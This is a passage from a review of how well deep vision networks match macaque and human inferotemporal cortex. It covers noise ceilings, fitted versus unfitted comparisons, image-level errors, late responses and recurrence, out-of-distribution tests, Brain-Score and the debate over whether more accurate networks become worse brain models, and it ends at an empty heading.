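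Their score, Kendall's *τ*, compares every pair of distances by which one is larger. It is the share of pairs ordered the same way in the model and the brain minus the share ordered oppositely, so a score of 0.24 means about 62% agreement, where guessing would give 50%. They estimated the ceiling from differences between people. The lower bound, 0.26, is how well one person's distances match the average of the others'. The upper bound, 0.48, is the best average score that any single table of distances could get with these four people.

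| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| HMAX, all layers | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 27 older models, fitted to human IT | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Deep network, fitted to human IT | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Layer 7 of the deep network, the last before the labels, was the best unfitted representation and fell just short of the lower bound of the noise ceiling. In the monkey data, its lead over the combined older models was not statistically significant, and two animals were too few to estimate a ceiling.

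In both species, IT responses to human and animal faces formed one cluster, although the faces look very different, and responses to animate things were separate from responses to inanimate ones. The older models grouped the human faces, which look alike, but largely failed to group them with animal faces or to separate animate from inanimate things. The deep network matched IT better, but it separated human from animal faces more strongly than IT does, and animate from inanimate things less strongly.

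Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained three linear classifiers on 884 other pictures, to tell animate from inanimate things, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies, and added the classifiers' outputs as new features. They then gave each of the eight layers and each new feature a single weight, choosing the 11 weights to match the distances in human IT. They fitted the weights on 88 images and tested them on the other eight, rotating which eight were held out. The weighted combination fell within the ceiling and matched monkey IT equally well, although the fit used no monkey data.

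The same procedure made the older models slightly worse, which is good evidence that fitting can't make just any set of features resemble IT. Reweighting could correct the proportions of features the deep network already had, but it couldn't supply the features the older models lacked.

Still, the researchers chose the three added features because they already knew that IT emphasises those divisions. They warn against overinterpreting the match and point out that every object was centred and the same size. The ceiling was also wide and rather low. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* raises a similar concern about a later study, in which fitted network features reached the ceiling for the lateral occipital cortex. That ceiling was a correlation of just under 0.2, so the variance described as "fully explained" was less than 4% of the total.

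### Nine networks that look alike after fitting

A network's match to IT can come from its design, its training or fitting. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, separated these contributions using nine networks of 8 to 201 layers and fMRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 images. They tested every network twice, once after ImageNet training and once with random weights.

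For each layer, they found the 100 directions in which its responses to 3,020 other photographs varied most, and computed a table of distances for each direction. They then chose 100 non-negative weights that brought the weighted sum of these tables as close as possible to the table from human IT, and combined the layers using another set of weights. They tested the result on images and people not used in the fit. This procedure can strengthen or weaken a network's main directions but can't mix them, so it is much less flexible than a regression with thousands of weights for every site.

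The averages below are shares of the explainable variance in the ranking of distances. The networks in the first row still had one fitted weight per layer.

| | Random weights | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting within layers | 12% | about 20% |
| Fitted within layers | about 20% | 48% |

Fitting a random network to IT data helped about as much as training it without fitting. Doing both helped far more than either alone, which suggests that training gives a network useful features but not in the proportions found in IT. Storrs and colleagues think this mismatch is unsurprising, since ImageNet has no category for people or faces and the human visual system does much more than name objects.

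Fitting also made the networks harder to tell apart. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the normal variation between people. After fitting within layers, none did. An experimenter would see some networks clearly outperform others in the unfitted scores, but would conclude from the fitted scores alone that a network's design hardly matters.

The 48% here and HMO's 48.5% measure different things. HMO's score is for predicting the responses of single sites in monkeys, while this one is for matching the ranking of distances in human brain scans. The scans were also so noisy that only about 16% of the variance was explainable, so the fitted networks explained about 8% of the total.

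### How much fitting is fair?

The random networks are the clearest reason for caution about fitted scores. They had not been trained to recognize objects, yet after fitting they matched human IT about as well as trained networks did without fitting. Part of a fitted score comes from the brain data used for fitting, and testing on new images doesn't remove that part because the same fitted weights are applied to those images.

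Flexible fitting can also put the wrong network first. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted a linear map from each network to the judgements, then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial judgements as variable as the real ones, and fitted all 20 networks to the artificial data from scratch. Even with millions of judgements, the network that had generated the data came first less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. The study concerns behaviour, and the error rate for IT recordings could be higher or lower, but small differences in fitted scores, such as those between the ImageNet-trained networks of 2014, are weak evidence either way.

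Comparing without any fitting also has problems. The strictest comparison would pair each network unit with one neuron. A network that carried the same information along rotated axes would fail this test, and so would another animal's brain, because no two animals have matching sets of neurons. Rotation does not change distances but stretching does, which is why the toy representations X and Y match so poorly when compared by distance.

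Some of the stretching comes from the experimenter's methods. Cadieu and colleagues divided each IT site's responses by their standard deviation, which gives more weight to sites whose responses vary little and less to those whose responses vary a lot. Electrodes and scanners also pick up some kinds of neuron more readily than others. Because measurement can distort the proportions of the features in this way, Storrs and colleagues argue for allowing a network's features to be reweighted before comparing its geometry with IT's.

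Their data also support fitting, because it revealed a real difference between V1 and IT that the raw distances did not show. Without fitting within layers, the layers that best matched human IT were no deeper than those that best matched V1. With fitting, the best match for V1 came about halfway through the networks and the best match for IT about 70% of the way through, as the anatomy would suggest.

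Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose finding the strictest kind of map that still accurately predicts one animal's brain area from the same area in another animal. Researchers would then use only that kind of map to predict the brain area from a network and the network from the brain area. A network that fails this test differs from the animals more than they differ from each other.

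Thobani and colleagues first compared maps on simulated animals, which were copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. A very strict map that paired individual units often failed to match the same layer across two copies. A very flexible map, itself a seven-layer network, made different layers look too much alike. Linear regression was only moderately accurate, because the copies' features were close to linearly related before each layer's nonlinearity, which disturbed the relation. A map that undid the nonlinearity, applied a linear fit and then reapplied the nonlinearity predicted better than linear regression and also separated the layers better. They report that such maps also predict accurately and separate brain areas clearly in mouse recordings and human scans.

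If they are right, strictness and accuracy conflict less than they seem to, and the 2014 regressions may have missed some of the variance because their map was linear. But no map that was both strict and accurate existed for the 2014 recordings, and it would have been hard to find one with two monkeys.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) predicts human fMRI patterns from four networks and checks whether each prediction is closest to the pattern for the right image, out of 515. The best score was 29% with a map that does little more than rotate the features, and 51% with ridge regression, a looser map. Matching one person's brain to another's, by a somewhat different method, gave 82%. Switching to ridge regression therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the best network score and the brain-to-brain score.

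## Harder images, later responses and unfamiliar stimuli

A network can match IT on average but go wrong on particular images, or match only the first part of IT's response. The 2014 comparisons were poorly suited to detecting either problem, because they pooled hundreds of images and Cadieu and colleagues counted spikes over a single 100-millisecond window. The comparisons also tested predictions on the same kind of image used for the fit. Later experiments looked at single images, shorter time windows and other kinds of image, and the networks did worse in most of them.

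### Errors on objects and errors on images

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared the mistakes of 1,472 people, five macaques and six networks trained on ImageNet. The people did the task online and the monkeys did it on touchscreens in their home cages, for a total of about 1.8 million trials.

The 2,400 images showed 24 objects and were rendered much like the 2014 images. On each trial, a person or monkey saw one image for 100 milliseconds, then plain pictures of two objects, and chose the object that had been in the image. The 24 objects make 276 possible pairs. For each network, the researchers trained a new classifier on the features of the next-to-last layer.

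They scored every system with *d*′, a measure that corrects for a bias towards one answer. It takes how often the system answers "dog" to dogs and how often it answers "dog" to other things, converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A system that answers "dog" to 84% of dogs and 16% of other objects scores about 1 − (−1) = 2. One that answers "dog" 84% of the time regardless of the image scores 0.

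The researchers then correlated each system's pattern of scores with the human pattern, correcting for noise so that a perfect match would score 1.

| Pattern compared with people's | Five other people | Five monkeys | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each object | 0.97 | 0.90 | In or near the primate range |
| Difficulty of each pair of objects | 0.94 | 0.77 | Above 0.8 |
| Difficulty of each image | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 at best |
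| Difficulty of each image with each wrong answer | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 at best |

The networks resemble people in the first two rows. For instance, people, monkeys and networks all tend to confuse camels with dogs. The last two rows are based on 240 of the images, each with about 1,400 human responses. The researchers subtracted the average score for each object, so to do well a network had to make more errors on the same pictures of camels as people did, not just on camels in general. Squaring the correlations in the third row shows that the monkeys account for 59% of the explainable variation and the best network for 38%.

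Rajalingham and colleagues tried several changes to the best network, Inception-v3. They gave it an input that was sharp in the centre and blurred towards the edges, like the retina's, changed its final classifier, and trained it further on 6.9 million rendered images of 1,049 other objects. None of these changes brought its errors significantly closer to people's, and training on rendered images alone made the match worse. Pooling several copies of the network, trained from different starting weights, did not eliminate the difference either.

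Networks with different designs also deviated from people in similar ways. Inception-v3's deviations shared about 70% of their explainable variance with those of the other designs, but only 39% with the monkeys' deviations. The cause is therefore probably something the networks have in common, such as their training photographs or the one-way flow of signals through their layers. The object's size, position, pose and contrast together explained only about 10% of the deviations.

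Small differences mean less here because the testing was online and nobody could check where people were looking. In the McGovern Institute's *testing the limits of artificial visual recognition systems* (2018), DiCarlo called the result both half-empty and half-full, because the networks were still far more human-like than systems from a few years earlier.

### Images that monkeys solve and a network misses

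In 2019, DiCarlo's group reported how IT responds when a monkey recognises an object that a network gets wrong. They used 1,320 images of ten objects, 1,120 of them rendered and 200 ordinary photographs. In some images, another object covered part of the target, or parts of the target were missing. They tested 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet (Krizhevsky and colleagues' network).

The researchers calculated *d*′ for each image and picked out two groups. In the 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys' *d*′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's. In the 149 "control" images, the two were within 0.4 of each other. A gap of 1.5 is large. For example, if a monkey and a network both mistake 16% of other objects for dogs, the monkey could recognise a dog 84% of the time and the network 31% of the time.

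The researchers saw no obvious visual difference between the groups of images, but monkeys took about 12 milliseconds longer to respond to the challenge images, and people about 25 milliseconds longer.

While the monkeys did the task, the researchers recorded from 424 IT sites. They divided the response into 10-millisecond slices and trained linear classifiers on the spike counts in each slice. For each image, they noted when the classifiers first became as accurate as the monkeys. The classifiers reached that accuracy on about 97% of the control images and 91% of the challenge images. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and about 30 milliseconds later, at 145 milliseconds, for challenge images.

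IT's responses to the two groups of images began within a fraction of a millisecond of each other, so late-arriving signals don't explain the delay for the challenge images. Difficulty for the monkeys doesn't explain it either, because the researchers had balanced the two groups for the monkeys' accuracy. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained when they evened out brightness, contrast and similar properties across the images.

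The delay also did not depend on the task. It was about 28 milliseconds when the same monkeys only looked at the images, and about 34 milliseconds in the recordings used in the 2014 studies, which came from two monkeys that had never trained on the task.

### How well AlexNet predicts the later response

The group also fitted a separate regression from AlexNet's next-to-last layer to each IT site for each 10-millisecond slice. The network explained 44% of the explainable variance at the median site between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% from 150 to 200 milliseconds.

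Each time slice had its own regression weights, so the drop did not come from applying early weights to late responses. The score also corrects for noise, and the late responses were still fairly reliable.

However, the images also changed from slice to slice, because the researchers scored each slice only on images that IT had not solved before then. The late scores therefore come from images that took IT longer, and the fall from 44% to below 20% reflects both later responses and harder images.

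Cadieu and colleagues counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds. That window included the time at which IT typically solved the challenge images, but it combined the early response, which AlexNet predicts fairly well, with part of the late one. A single spike count can't show that the fit changes within the window.

### Recurrent processing and other explanations

In AlexNet, signals pass through each layer once, from the image to the label. The brain also has recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or within the same area, so it can process an image more than once. Each stage takes roughly 10 to 15 milliseconds, so a delay of 30 milliseconds leaves time for at least two more stages.

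The researchers tested this idea with other networks. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses about 6 percentage points better than eight-layer networks. They also solved more of the challenge images, and IT took even longer to solve the ones they still missed. The researchers also tested CORnet, a recurrent network that has only four areas but runs signals through each one several times. Its first passes were better at predicting early IT responses, and its later passes at predicting late ones.

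In another experiment, a scrambled picture replaced each image after a short time. Such a mask is thought to interrupt recurrent processing while leaving the first sweep of signals mostly intact. Monkeys scored 0.81 lower in *d*′ on challenge images than on control images when the image was visible for 67 milliseconds, but the difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds.

None of these results proves that recurrent connections are responsible. The deeper networks have no recurrent connections and still predict the late responses better than AlexNet does. This shows that further processing steps help, but the brain could perform those steps along a slower one-way route. A mask also evokes its own signals in IT, which could disrupt late activity whether or not that activity depends on recurrent connections. Neurons also become less responsive as they fire, which could change the pattern of activity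 without any recurrent signals, though it is less clear why this would make the object easier to identify.

The delay was about 22 milliseconds among the fastest-responding quarter of sites and 18 among the slowest. The researchers therefore ruled out one version of the slow-route explanation, in which only slow neurons carry the late object information. If that were the case, the delay should have disappeared among the fastest sites.

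Recurrence is still the most plausible explanation, because the connections exist and the timing fits. The signals could circulate within IT, return from IT to V4 and earlier areas, or come from the prefrontal cortex or subcortical areas. To find out which, experimenters would have to silence each route in turn and see whether the late responses disappear.

### Looking at images and working with them

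The monkeys in the 2014 study only had to look at a dot. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) tested whether the monkeys' task affects how well networks predict IT. They recorded from 155 sites in one macaque and 109 in another while the animals viewed 1,320 images, once passively and once while identifying the objects. They used 38 recent networks to predict the recorded responses.

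Forward predictivity, which measures how well network units predict IT responses, was lower during the task than during passive viewing. The researchers had expected it to be higher, because developers had optimised the networks for recognising objects. The drop was much larger for responses between 170 and 200 milliseconds than for those between 70 and 100. When IT responses were used to predict network units, the overall difference between passive and active viewing was not significant.

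Fide and colleagues call the differences modest and give test statistics, not percentages. For the overall drop, *t* = 15.8 across 38 networks, so the average drop was about 2.6 times its standard deviation across networks, and nearly all the networks must have done worse. A drop this consistent can still be small. The statistic also doesn't show that other monkeys would give the same result, because all 38 networks were predicting responses from the same two monkeys.

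IT responses during the task also better predicted which images the animals got right. The researchers worked out how IT activity changed between passive and active viewing and applied the same change to the networks' features. This improved the networks' predictions of behaviour, which suggests that the task adds something useful to IT activity that the networks lack.

They interpret the missing part as recurrent processing, but some of it could be less directly visual. A monkey about to choose may be more attentive or may expect a reward. If these states vary consistently from one image to another, they will affect IT responses in ways that a network given only the image can't fully predict. Either way, passive viewing in 2014 probably made the networks look slightly better at predicting IT than they would have during a task.

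### Abstract shapes and hidden objects

Many older studies of IT used simple shapes, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used recordings of 119 IT neurons responding to 64 such shapes. Some were regular, such as simple symmetrical figures, and others were irregular, with curved or straight outlines. Neither pixel differences nor HMAX had explained the neurons' responses.

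The researchers compared the distances between responses to the shapes in IT with those in AlexNet and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, without fitting any weights. The best layers reached a rank correlation of about 0.60 with IT, just below the noise ceiling. An untrained AlexNet reached about 0.40, so training on photographs had improved the match to IT even for abstract shapes.

The match with IT was best in the deep convolutional layers and fell in later layers, most sharply in the VGG networks. In all three networks, the last two layers matched IT no better than the first layer did. Cadieu and colleagues used the next-to-last layer for comparisons with IT, and an experimenter who tested only that layer would have concluded that the resemblance doesn't extend to abstract shapes. People's judgements of which shapes look alike, however, matched the last layers best.

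Kalfas and colleagues also found that a random tenth of the responsive units in AlexNet's best layer, 315 units, gave about the same match as the full layer. In VGG-19, about 100 units were enough. Small samples of units can evidently preserve a layer's geometry, at least for these shapes.

The resemblance is weaker for individual units. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared units in AlexNet and VGG-16 with published recordings from IT. Network units and IT neurons responded over a similar range of object sizes, typically about twofold in AlexNet and threefold in IT. But most IT neurons preferred one view of a rotating object, whereas the network units often preferred several.

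Such differences in tuning are compatible with a matching geometry. The responses to partly covered shapes are harder to reconcile with one. When black squares covered part of a shape, IT neurons responded less strongly but kept their preferences among shapes. With half the shape covered, the VGG-16 units that Tripp examined responded weakly and almost identically to every shape. If all the units in a layer did this, no weighted sum of them could tell the shapes apart. The 2014 images did not test the effect of covering part of an object.

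### Where an object seems to be

IT also carries information about where an object is. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, trained linear decoders to predict an object's position from IT responses. When the decoders used more than 150 IT sites, their predictions correlated with the true position at 0.60 horizontally and 0.68 vertically. The same method gave 0.84 and 0.87 for VGG-16, and 0.59 and 0.70 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The researchers did not equalise noise or feature counts in this comparison, so VGG-16's higher scores do not show that it represents position better than IT does.

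The main test separated an object's real position from its apparent position. After someone watches a pattern drift to the right, a stationary object looks shifted to the left. Among 22 people, the average shift was 0.20 degrees to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion.

The researchers showed monkeys drifting patterns for three seconds, followed by a stationary object. They then decoded the object's position with a decoder trained on responses recorded without the patterns. After rightward motion, the decoded position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left. After leftward motion, it shifted 0.14 degrees to the right, which was not significantly different from zero. The evidence that IT encodes perceived position therefore comes mostly from one direction of motion. The perceptual reports also came from people, not from the monkeys.

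An ordinary network will always fail this test because it processes each picture separately, so it must give the same position before and after the drifting pattern. The researchers therefore made the units' responses in five networks weaken over time at rates measured in IT. They also tested SlowFast, a network trained on video, and ConvRNN, which has recurrent connections. The table shows how far apart the decoded positions were after leftward and rightward motion.

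| | Difference in horizontal position |
|---|---|
| Monkey IT | 0.84° |
| People's reports | 0.33° |
| Five networks with tiring units | Less than 0.002° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.002° |

Recurrent connections may be necessary to match IT's later responses, but ConvRNN's result shows that adding them is not always enough to reproduce the effects of what an animal has just seen. Yakubovskaya and colleagues produced a shift by changing the networks' features the way motion had changed IT's responses. This shows that the features can represent the shift, but the change came from the monkeys' data.

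### Predicting responses to new kinds of image

When researchers split one set of images at random, as in the 2014 regressions, the test images are new but of the same kind as the training images. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter split. Its data are neural responses to 8,233 natural images, recorded in seven monkeys, mostly at sites in IT, with a few in V2 and V4.

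For each recording session, they ranked the images by a simple property, such as colour saturation, hue, brightness, contrast or colour temperature. They fitted the regression on the lower three quarters of the images and tested it on the top quarter. They did this with eight networks and divided each score by the score from an ordinary random split.

The ratio ranged from 0.66, for a network called CLIP on images with high colour temperature, to 0.20, for a vision transformer on highly saturated images. Each ratio is a share of the network's ordinary score, so if a network explains 50% of the explainable variance in IT on ordinary test images, a ratio of 0.20 means that it explains 10% on the new kind.

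Predictions tended to get worse as the test images got further from the training images. Madan and colleagues used a trained network's features to find the most similar training image for each test image. Across all their splits by image property, the average distance between these pairs had a rank correlation of −0.45 with the prediction score.

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, made a larger change to the images, though their recordings come from V4, not IT. They fitted 38 networks to responses from three monkeys viewing rendered objects on natural backgrounds, then tested the predictions on more images of this kind and on computer-generated abstract patterns.

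| | Rendered objects | Abstract patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores across networks | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Sites predicted well by one network, ResNet-50 | 85% | 38% |

"Well" here means a correlation above 0.6. The correlation was below 0.4 at 40% of the sites for the abstract patterns and at none of the sites for the rendered objects.

Such drops can occur even when the network contains the right features. Suppose a neuron's response always equals the network's first feature, and in the training images the second feature always has the same value as the first. Ridge regression will then give each feature a weight of about one half, and its predictions will be almost perfect. If the two features vary independently in the new images, the same weights will explain only 50% of the variance.

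Ren and Bashivan found signs of this problem. When they fitted the regression to responses to abstract patterns, it predicted responses to other abstract patterns better than before, but hardly predicted responses to rendered objects. The network's features could account for responses to either kind of image fairly well, but weights fitted to one kind did not work for the other.

It would help to know how well one monkey's neurons predict another's under the same conditions. If those predictions fell just as far, the drop would mostly reflect the limits of fitting weights to a narrow set of images. If they held up, the network's features would be the more likely problem. The low ratios show that a network can score well on familiar kinds of image without being a general model of IT, but without the comparison between monkeys we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the network.

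### Which images make a fair test?

Testing a network only on images it gets wrong guarantees it a low score. Suppose two systems each recognise 80% of 1,000 images, and their errors are unrelated. The second system will recognise about 160 of the 200 images that the first gets wrong, so on those images it scores about 80% and the first scores 0%. Choosing the second system's failures instead would reverse the result, although the two systems are equally accurate on the full set.

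DiCarlo's group chose challenge images that the monkeys solved and AlexNet missed, but included no group that AlexNet solved and the monkeys missed. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how IT solves images that the network can't, and the IT timing they measured had played no part in choosing the images. Their control images also let them compare challenge and control images at the same level of monkey accuracy. But the challenge images alone can't show how close AlexNet is to a monkey overall.

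Rajalingham and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing images at random from a wide range of positions, sizes and poses, rather than searching for images that make networks fail. They argue that a complete model of primate recognition should match primates on every image, so a mismatch on any set is enough to reject it. This is right for testing the claim that a network and a primate behave identically. But whether a network is nearly as good as IT is a matter of degree, and the answer depends on which images the experimenter includes and how often each kind appears.

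A random sample from a clearly described range of images is therefore the best basis for an overall score. It should include photographs as well as rendered scenes, and objects that are partly hidden. Images on which networks and primates disagree are a useful addition if the experimenter looks both for images that primates recognise better and for images that networks recognise better. It is better to choose these images using half of the behavioural trials and score them on the other half. Otherwise some will qualify only because the monkeys happened to do well on them, and the gap between monkeys and networks will look larger than it is.

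The test should also contain images that primates find hard. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures, argues that a good model should reproduce primates' errors and their failures on unfamiliar images as well as their average accuracy. By this standard, outperforming monkeys at recognising upside-down, half-hidden chairs would count against a network as a model of monkey vision.

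Unusual images also help distinguish between networks. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, AlexNet and a vision transformer differed by at most 10 percentage points in predicting human brain responses to ordinary images, with AlexNet ahead in the lower visual areas. On artificial images, the difference reached 25 points and the transformer was ahead in both lower and higher areas, so which network was better for the lower areas depended on the images used.

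Averaging the different kinds of image into one score would hide these differences. If a network explains 50% of the variance on ordinary images and 10% on unusual ones, the average is 46% when nine tenths of the images are ordinary and 30% when half are. Neither proportion is the correct one, so experimenters should report the scores separately. They should also report whether the regression was fitted to any of the unusual images. If it was, the score shows whether one set of weights can cover every kind of image; otherwise, it shows whether weights learned from ordinary images still work on new kinds.

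## Whether more accurate networks match IT better

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that among thousands of small networks, those that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT better. Networks have since become larger and far more accurate, but their fit to IT has not kept pace, and researchers disagree about whether it has levelled off or started to fall.

### Brain-Score

Much of the evidence comes from Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they match neural recordings and behaviour. According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, Martin Schrimpf began it as a doctoral project at MIT, which now develops it with EPFL, where he works. Researchers upload a network and see how it compares with data from dozens of experiments. Anyone can run a few of the tests on their own computer, but the rest run only through the website, which makes it harder to tune a network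 to the test data.

Schrimpf et al. (2020) argue in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* that the field will progress faster if each model has to account for many experiments at once, and that no single laboratory can supply all of those experiments.

One of the IT tests uses the 168 sites from the 2014 studies. It uses a regression like the one in Cadieu and colleagues' paper, without matching feature counts or noise. The score is a noise-corrected correlation instead of a share of variance.

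The results form a table with a row for each network and a column for each test. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) points out that a benchmark needs some way to combine the columns, such as averaging them. Brain-Score has separate columns for V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour, so a network can rank highly overall without being especially good at predicting IT.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) report in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* that a vision transformer with 86 million parameters led the neural ranking in September 2026. It has only about 40% more parameters than Krizhevsky and colleagues' 2012 network. Huang and colleagues report IT scores between 0.546 and 0.627 for another network.

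A good IT score does not guarantee that a network resembles primate vision in other ways. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.10) between the IT scores of 12 networks and how well their features grouped textures into the categories people use, although 12 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

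### The early rise

ImageNet accuracy usually means the share of test photographs for which a network's first guess is correct. Krizhevsky and colleagues' network scored roughly 60%. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) found that the link between accuracy and brain-likeness weakened at about 70% accuracy. The most accurate network they tested reached 82.9%. Some smaller networks were more brain-like than many of the most accurate ones.

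The networks of 2014 were therefore still in the range of accuracy where more accurate networks predicted IT better. Experimenters at the time could not have known that this trend would weaken.

### The case for a decline

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, examined 104 networks on Brain-Score. An earlier analysis had found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and how well they predicted IT responses. In the newer data, the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting IT responses in all three sets of recordings they checked.

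Many of the images in those recordings were grey, rendered scenes, whereas the networks had trained on photographs. Linsley and colleagues therefore used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed colour photographs. The electrodes were in face patches, small regions of IT that respond strongly to faces. They recorded 63 neurons from two patches in one monkey and 32 from one patch in the other.

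Each monkey saw a different set of only 14 photographs. The experimenters showed each photograph for 200 milliseconds at a time, moving it relative to the monkey's gaze so that a different part fell in the area of the visual field the neurons respond to. They used 256 positions for one monkey and 49 for the other. The responses form a map of which parts of each photograph drive a neuron.

To test a network, the researchers cut the photographs into patches that matched these positions. They fitted a regression from the network's features to the neurons' responses, then used it to predict the responses to the patches of a photograph left out of the fit. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and real responses across that photograph's patches, divided by the noise ceiling. They used the network's best-scoring layer.

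The correlation is calculated within one photograph at a time, so it measures whether the network can find the part that excites a neuron, but not whether it can predict which of two photographs excites the neuron more.

The researchers tested 135 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained without labels and networks trained to resist misleading changes to images. More accurate networks tended to predict the neurons' responses less well, and this trend held for every type. For example, ConvNeXt-tiny, a small network with 74.3% accuracy, predicted the responses as well as a ResNet with 84.9% accuracy. The ResNet's best-fitting units responded strongly to the background, whereas the neurons responded mostly to faces, to other objects and to context associated with faces.

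### Human-level accuracy

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the analysis to newer networks. On Brain-Score, fit to IT improved with accuracy until networks reached about 70% on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half the variance in IT responses. Beyond that point, fit declined as accuracy rose.

They also tested hundreds of ready-made networks on recordings in which monkeys looked at different parts of photographs. To compare the networks' accuracy with people's, they used a corrected version of ImageNet that allows several right answers for photographs of several objects. Five people had labelled 80% of its photographs. The accuracy of 111 networks (30%) fell within the confidence interval for human accuracy, and that of 4 (1%) was above it. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) lists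 91.0% as the highest accuracy on the ordinary version of ImageNet.

In 2014, people recognised the rendered objects better than networks did. Some networks have since reached human-level accuracy, but this did not make them match IT better. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, predicted IT about as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

Linsley and colleagues looked for design choices that might explain this. Among less accurate networks, fit to IT improved with ImageNet accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among more accurate networks, fit was unrelated to the number of layers or parameters, the training data, or whether the network was convolutional or a transformer.

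Some of this evidence is as consistent with a plateau as with a decline. ConvNeXt-tiny tied with the ResNet, and EVA-02 tied with MobileNetV3, which shows only that higher accuracy brought no improvement in these pairs. If design choices had no effect on fit among the more accurate networks, that would also be consistent with a plateau. The 2025 paper's abstract is worded more cautiously than the 2023 paper's title, describing alignment as "plateauing—and in some cases worsening".

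### Best networks and average networks

The trend lines in the 2025 paper follow the networks that predict IT best at each level of accuracy. The 2023 paper describes a similar limit, called a Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network beats it on both accuracy and fit to IT.

A front defined in this way always slopes downwards. If one network on it is more accurate than another, it must predict IT less well, because otherwise the other network would not be on the front. The slope alone therefore can't show that greater accuracy worsens the fit to IT. The table gives an invented example.

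| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Fit to IT |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.50 |
| B | 75% | 0.47 |
| C | 80% | 0.52 |
| D | 85% | 0.47 |
| E | 90% | 0.50 |

The correlation between accuracy and fit here is exactly zero. But only C and E are on the front, and the fit falls from 0.52 for C to 0.50 for E.

The best match to IT at a given accuracy also depends on how many networks people have tested at that accuracy. If the match varies randomly from network to network, the best of 50 will usually match IT better than the best of five. Few networks exceed human accuracy, so the best of them might match IT less well simply because there are fewer to choose from.

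The network that matches IT best is not the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, which matters to anyone choosing a model of IT. But showing that greater accuracy makes networks worse models of IT would require a downward trend among all the accurate networks, or a controlled experiment.

### Training networks to use the same parts of an image as people

Linsley and colleagues think that accurate networks have learned to rely on features that people and monkeys don't use, such as background textures or watermarks. They tested this with ClickMe, an online game in which people teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of a photograph that identify them. The highlights form a map of the important regions in each photograph, and different people's maps agree well.

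Researchers can make a similar map for a network by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's decision. In the 2025 paper, the best-matching network's maps explained about half the variance in the human maps. The match dropped steeply among networks more accurate than that one.

Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds the human maps to a network's training. For each photograph that has a human map, the program does the following:

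1. It calculates the network's own map of important pixels.
2. It blurs both maps to several degrees, so that they can match in broad outline as well as in detail.
3. It rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sets negative values to 0, which leaves only the regions of above-average importance.
4. It measures the difference between the two maps and adds it, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the ordinary error in the predicted label.

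Backpropagation then reduces both errors together, which trains the network to name the object correctly and to base its answer on roughly the same regions as people do. About 200,000 ImageNet photographs had human maps. For the rest, training used only the labelling error.

The researchers trained six networks of different designs this way. On average, the six predicted neurons in all three face patches significantly better than the best ordinary network did. Because the six had conventional designs, changing the training was enough to improve the fit.

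These recordings are particularly well suited to showing a benefit from the human maps, though. The score depends on finding the part of a photograph that excites a neuron in a face patch, and the maps direct a network towards the object and away from the background. The benefit might be smaller for neurons elsewhere in IT, or in a test that compares responses to different photographs. With 14 photographs per monkey, it is also hard to know how far the improvement extends to other images.

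### The case for a plateau

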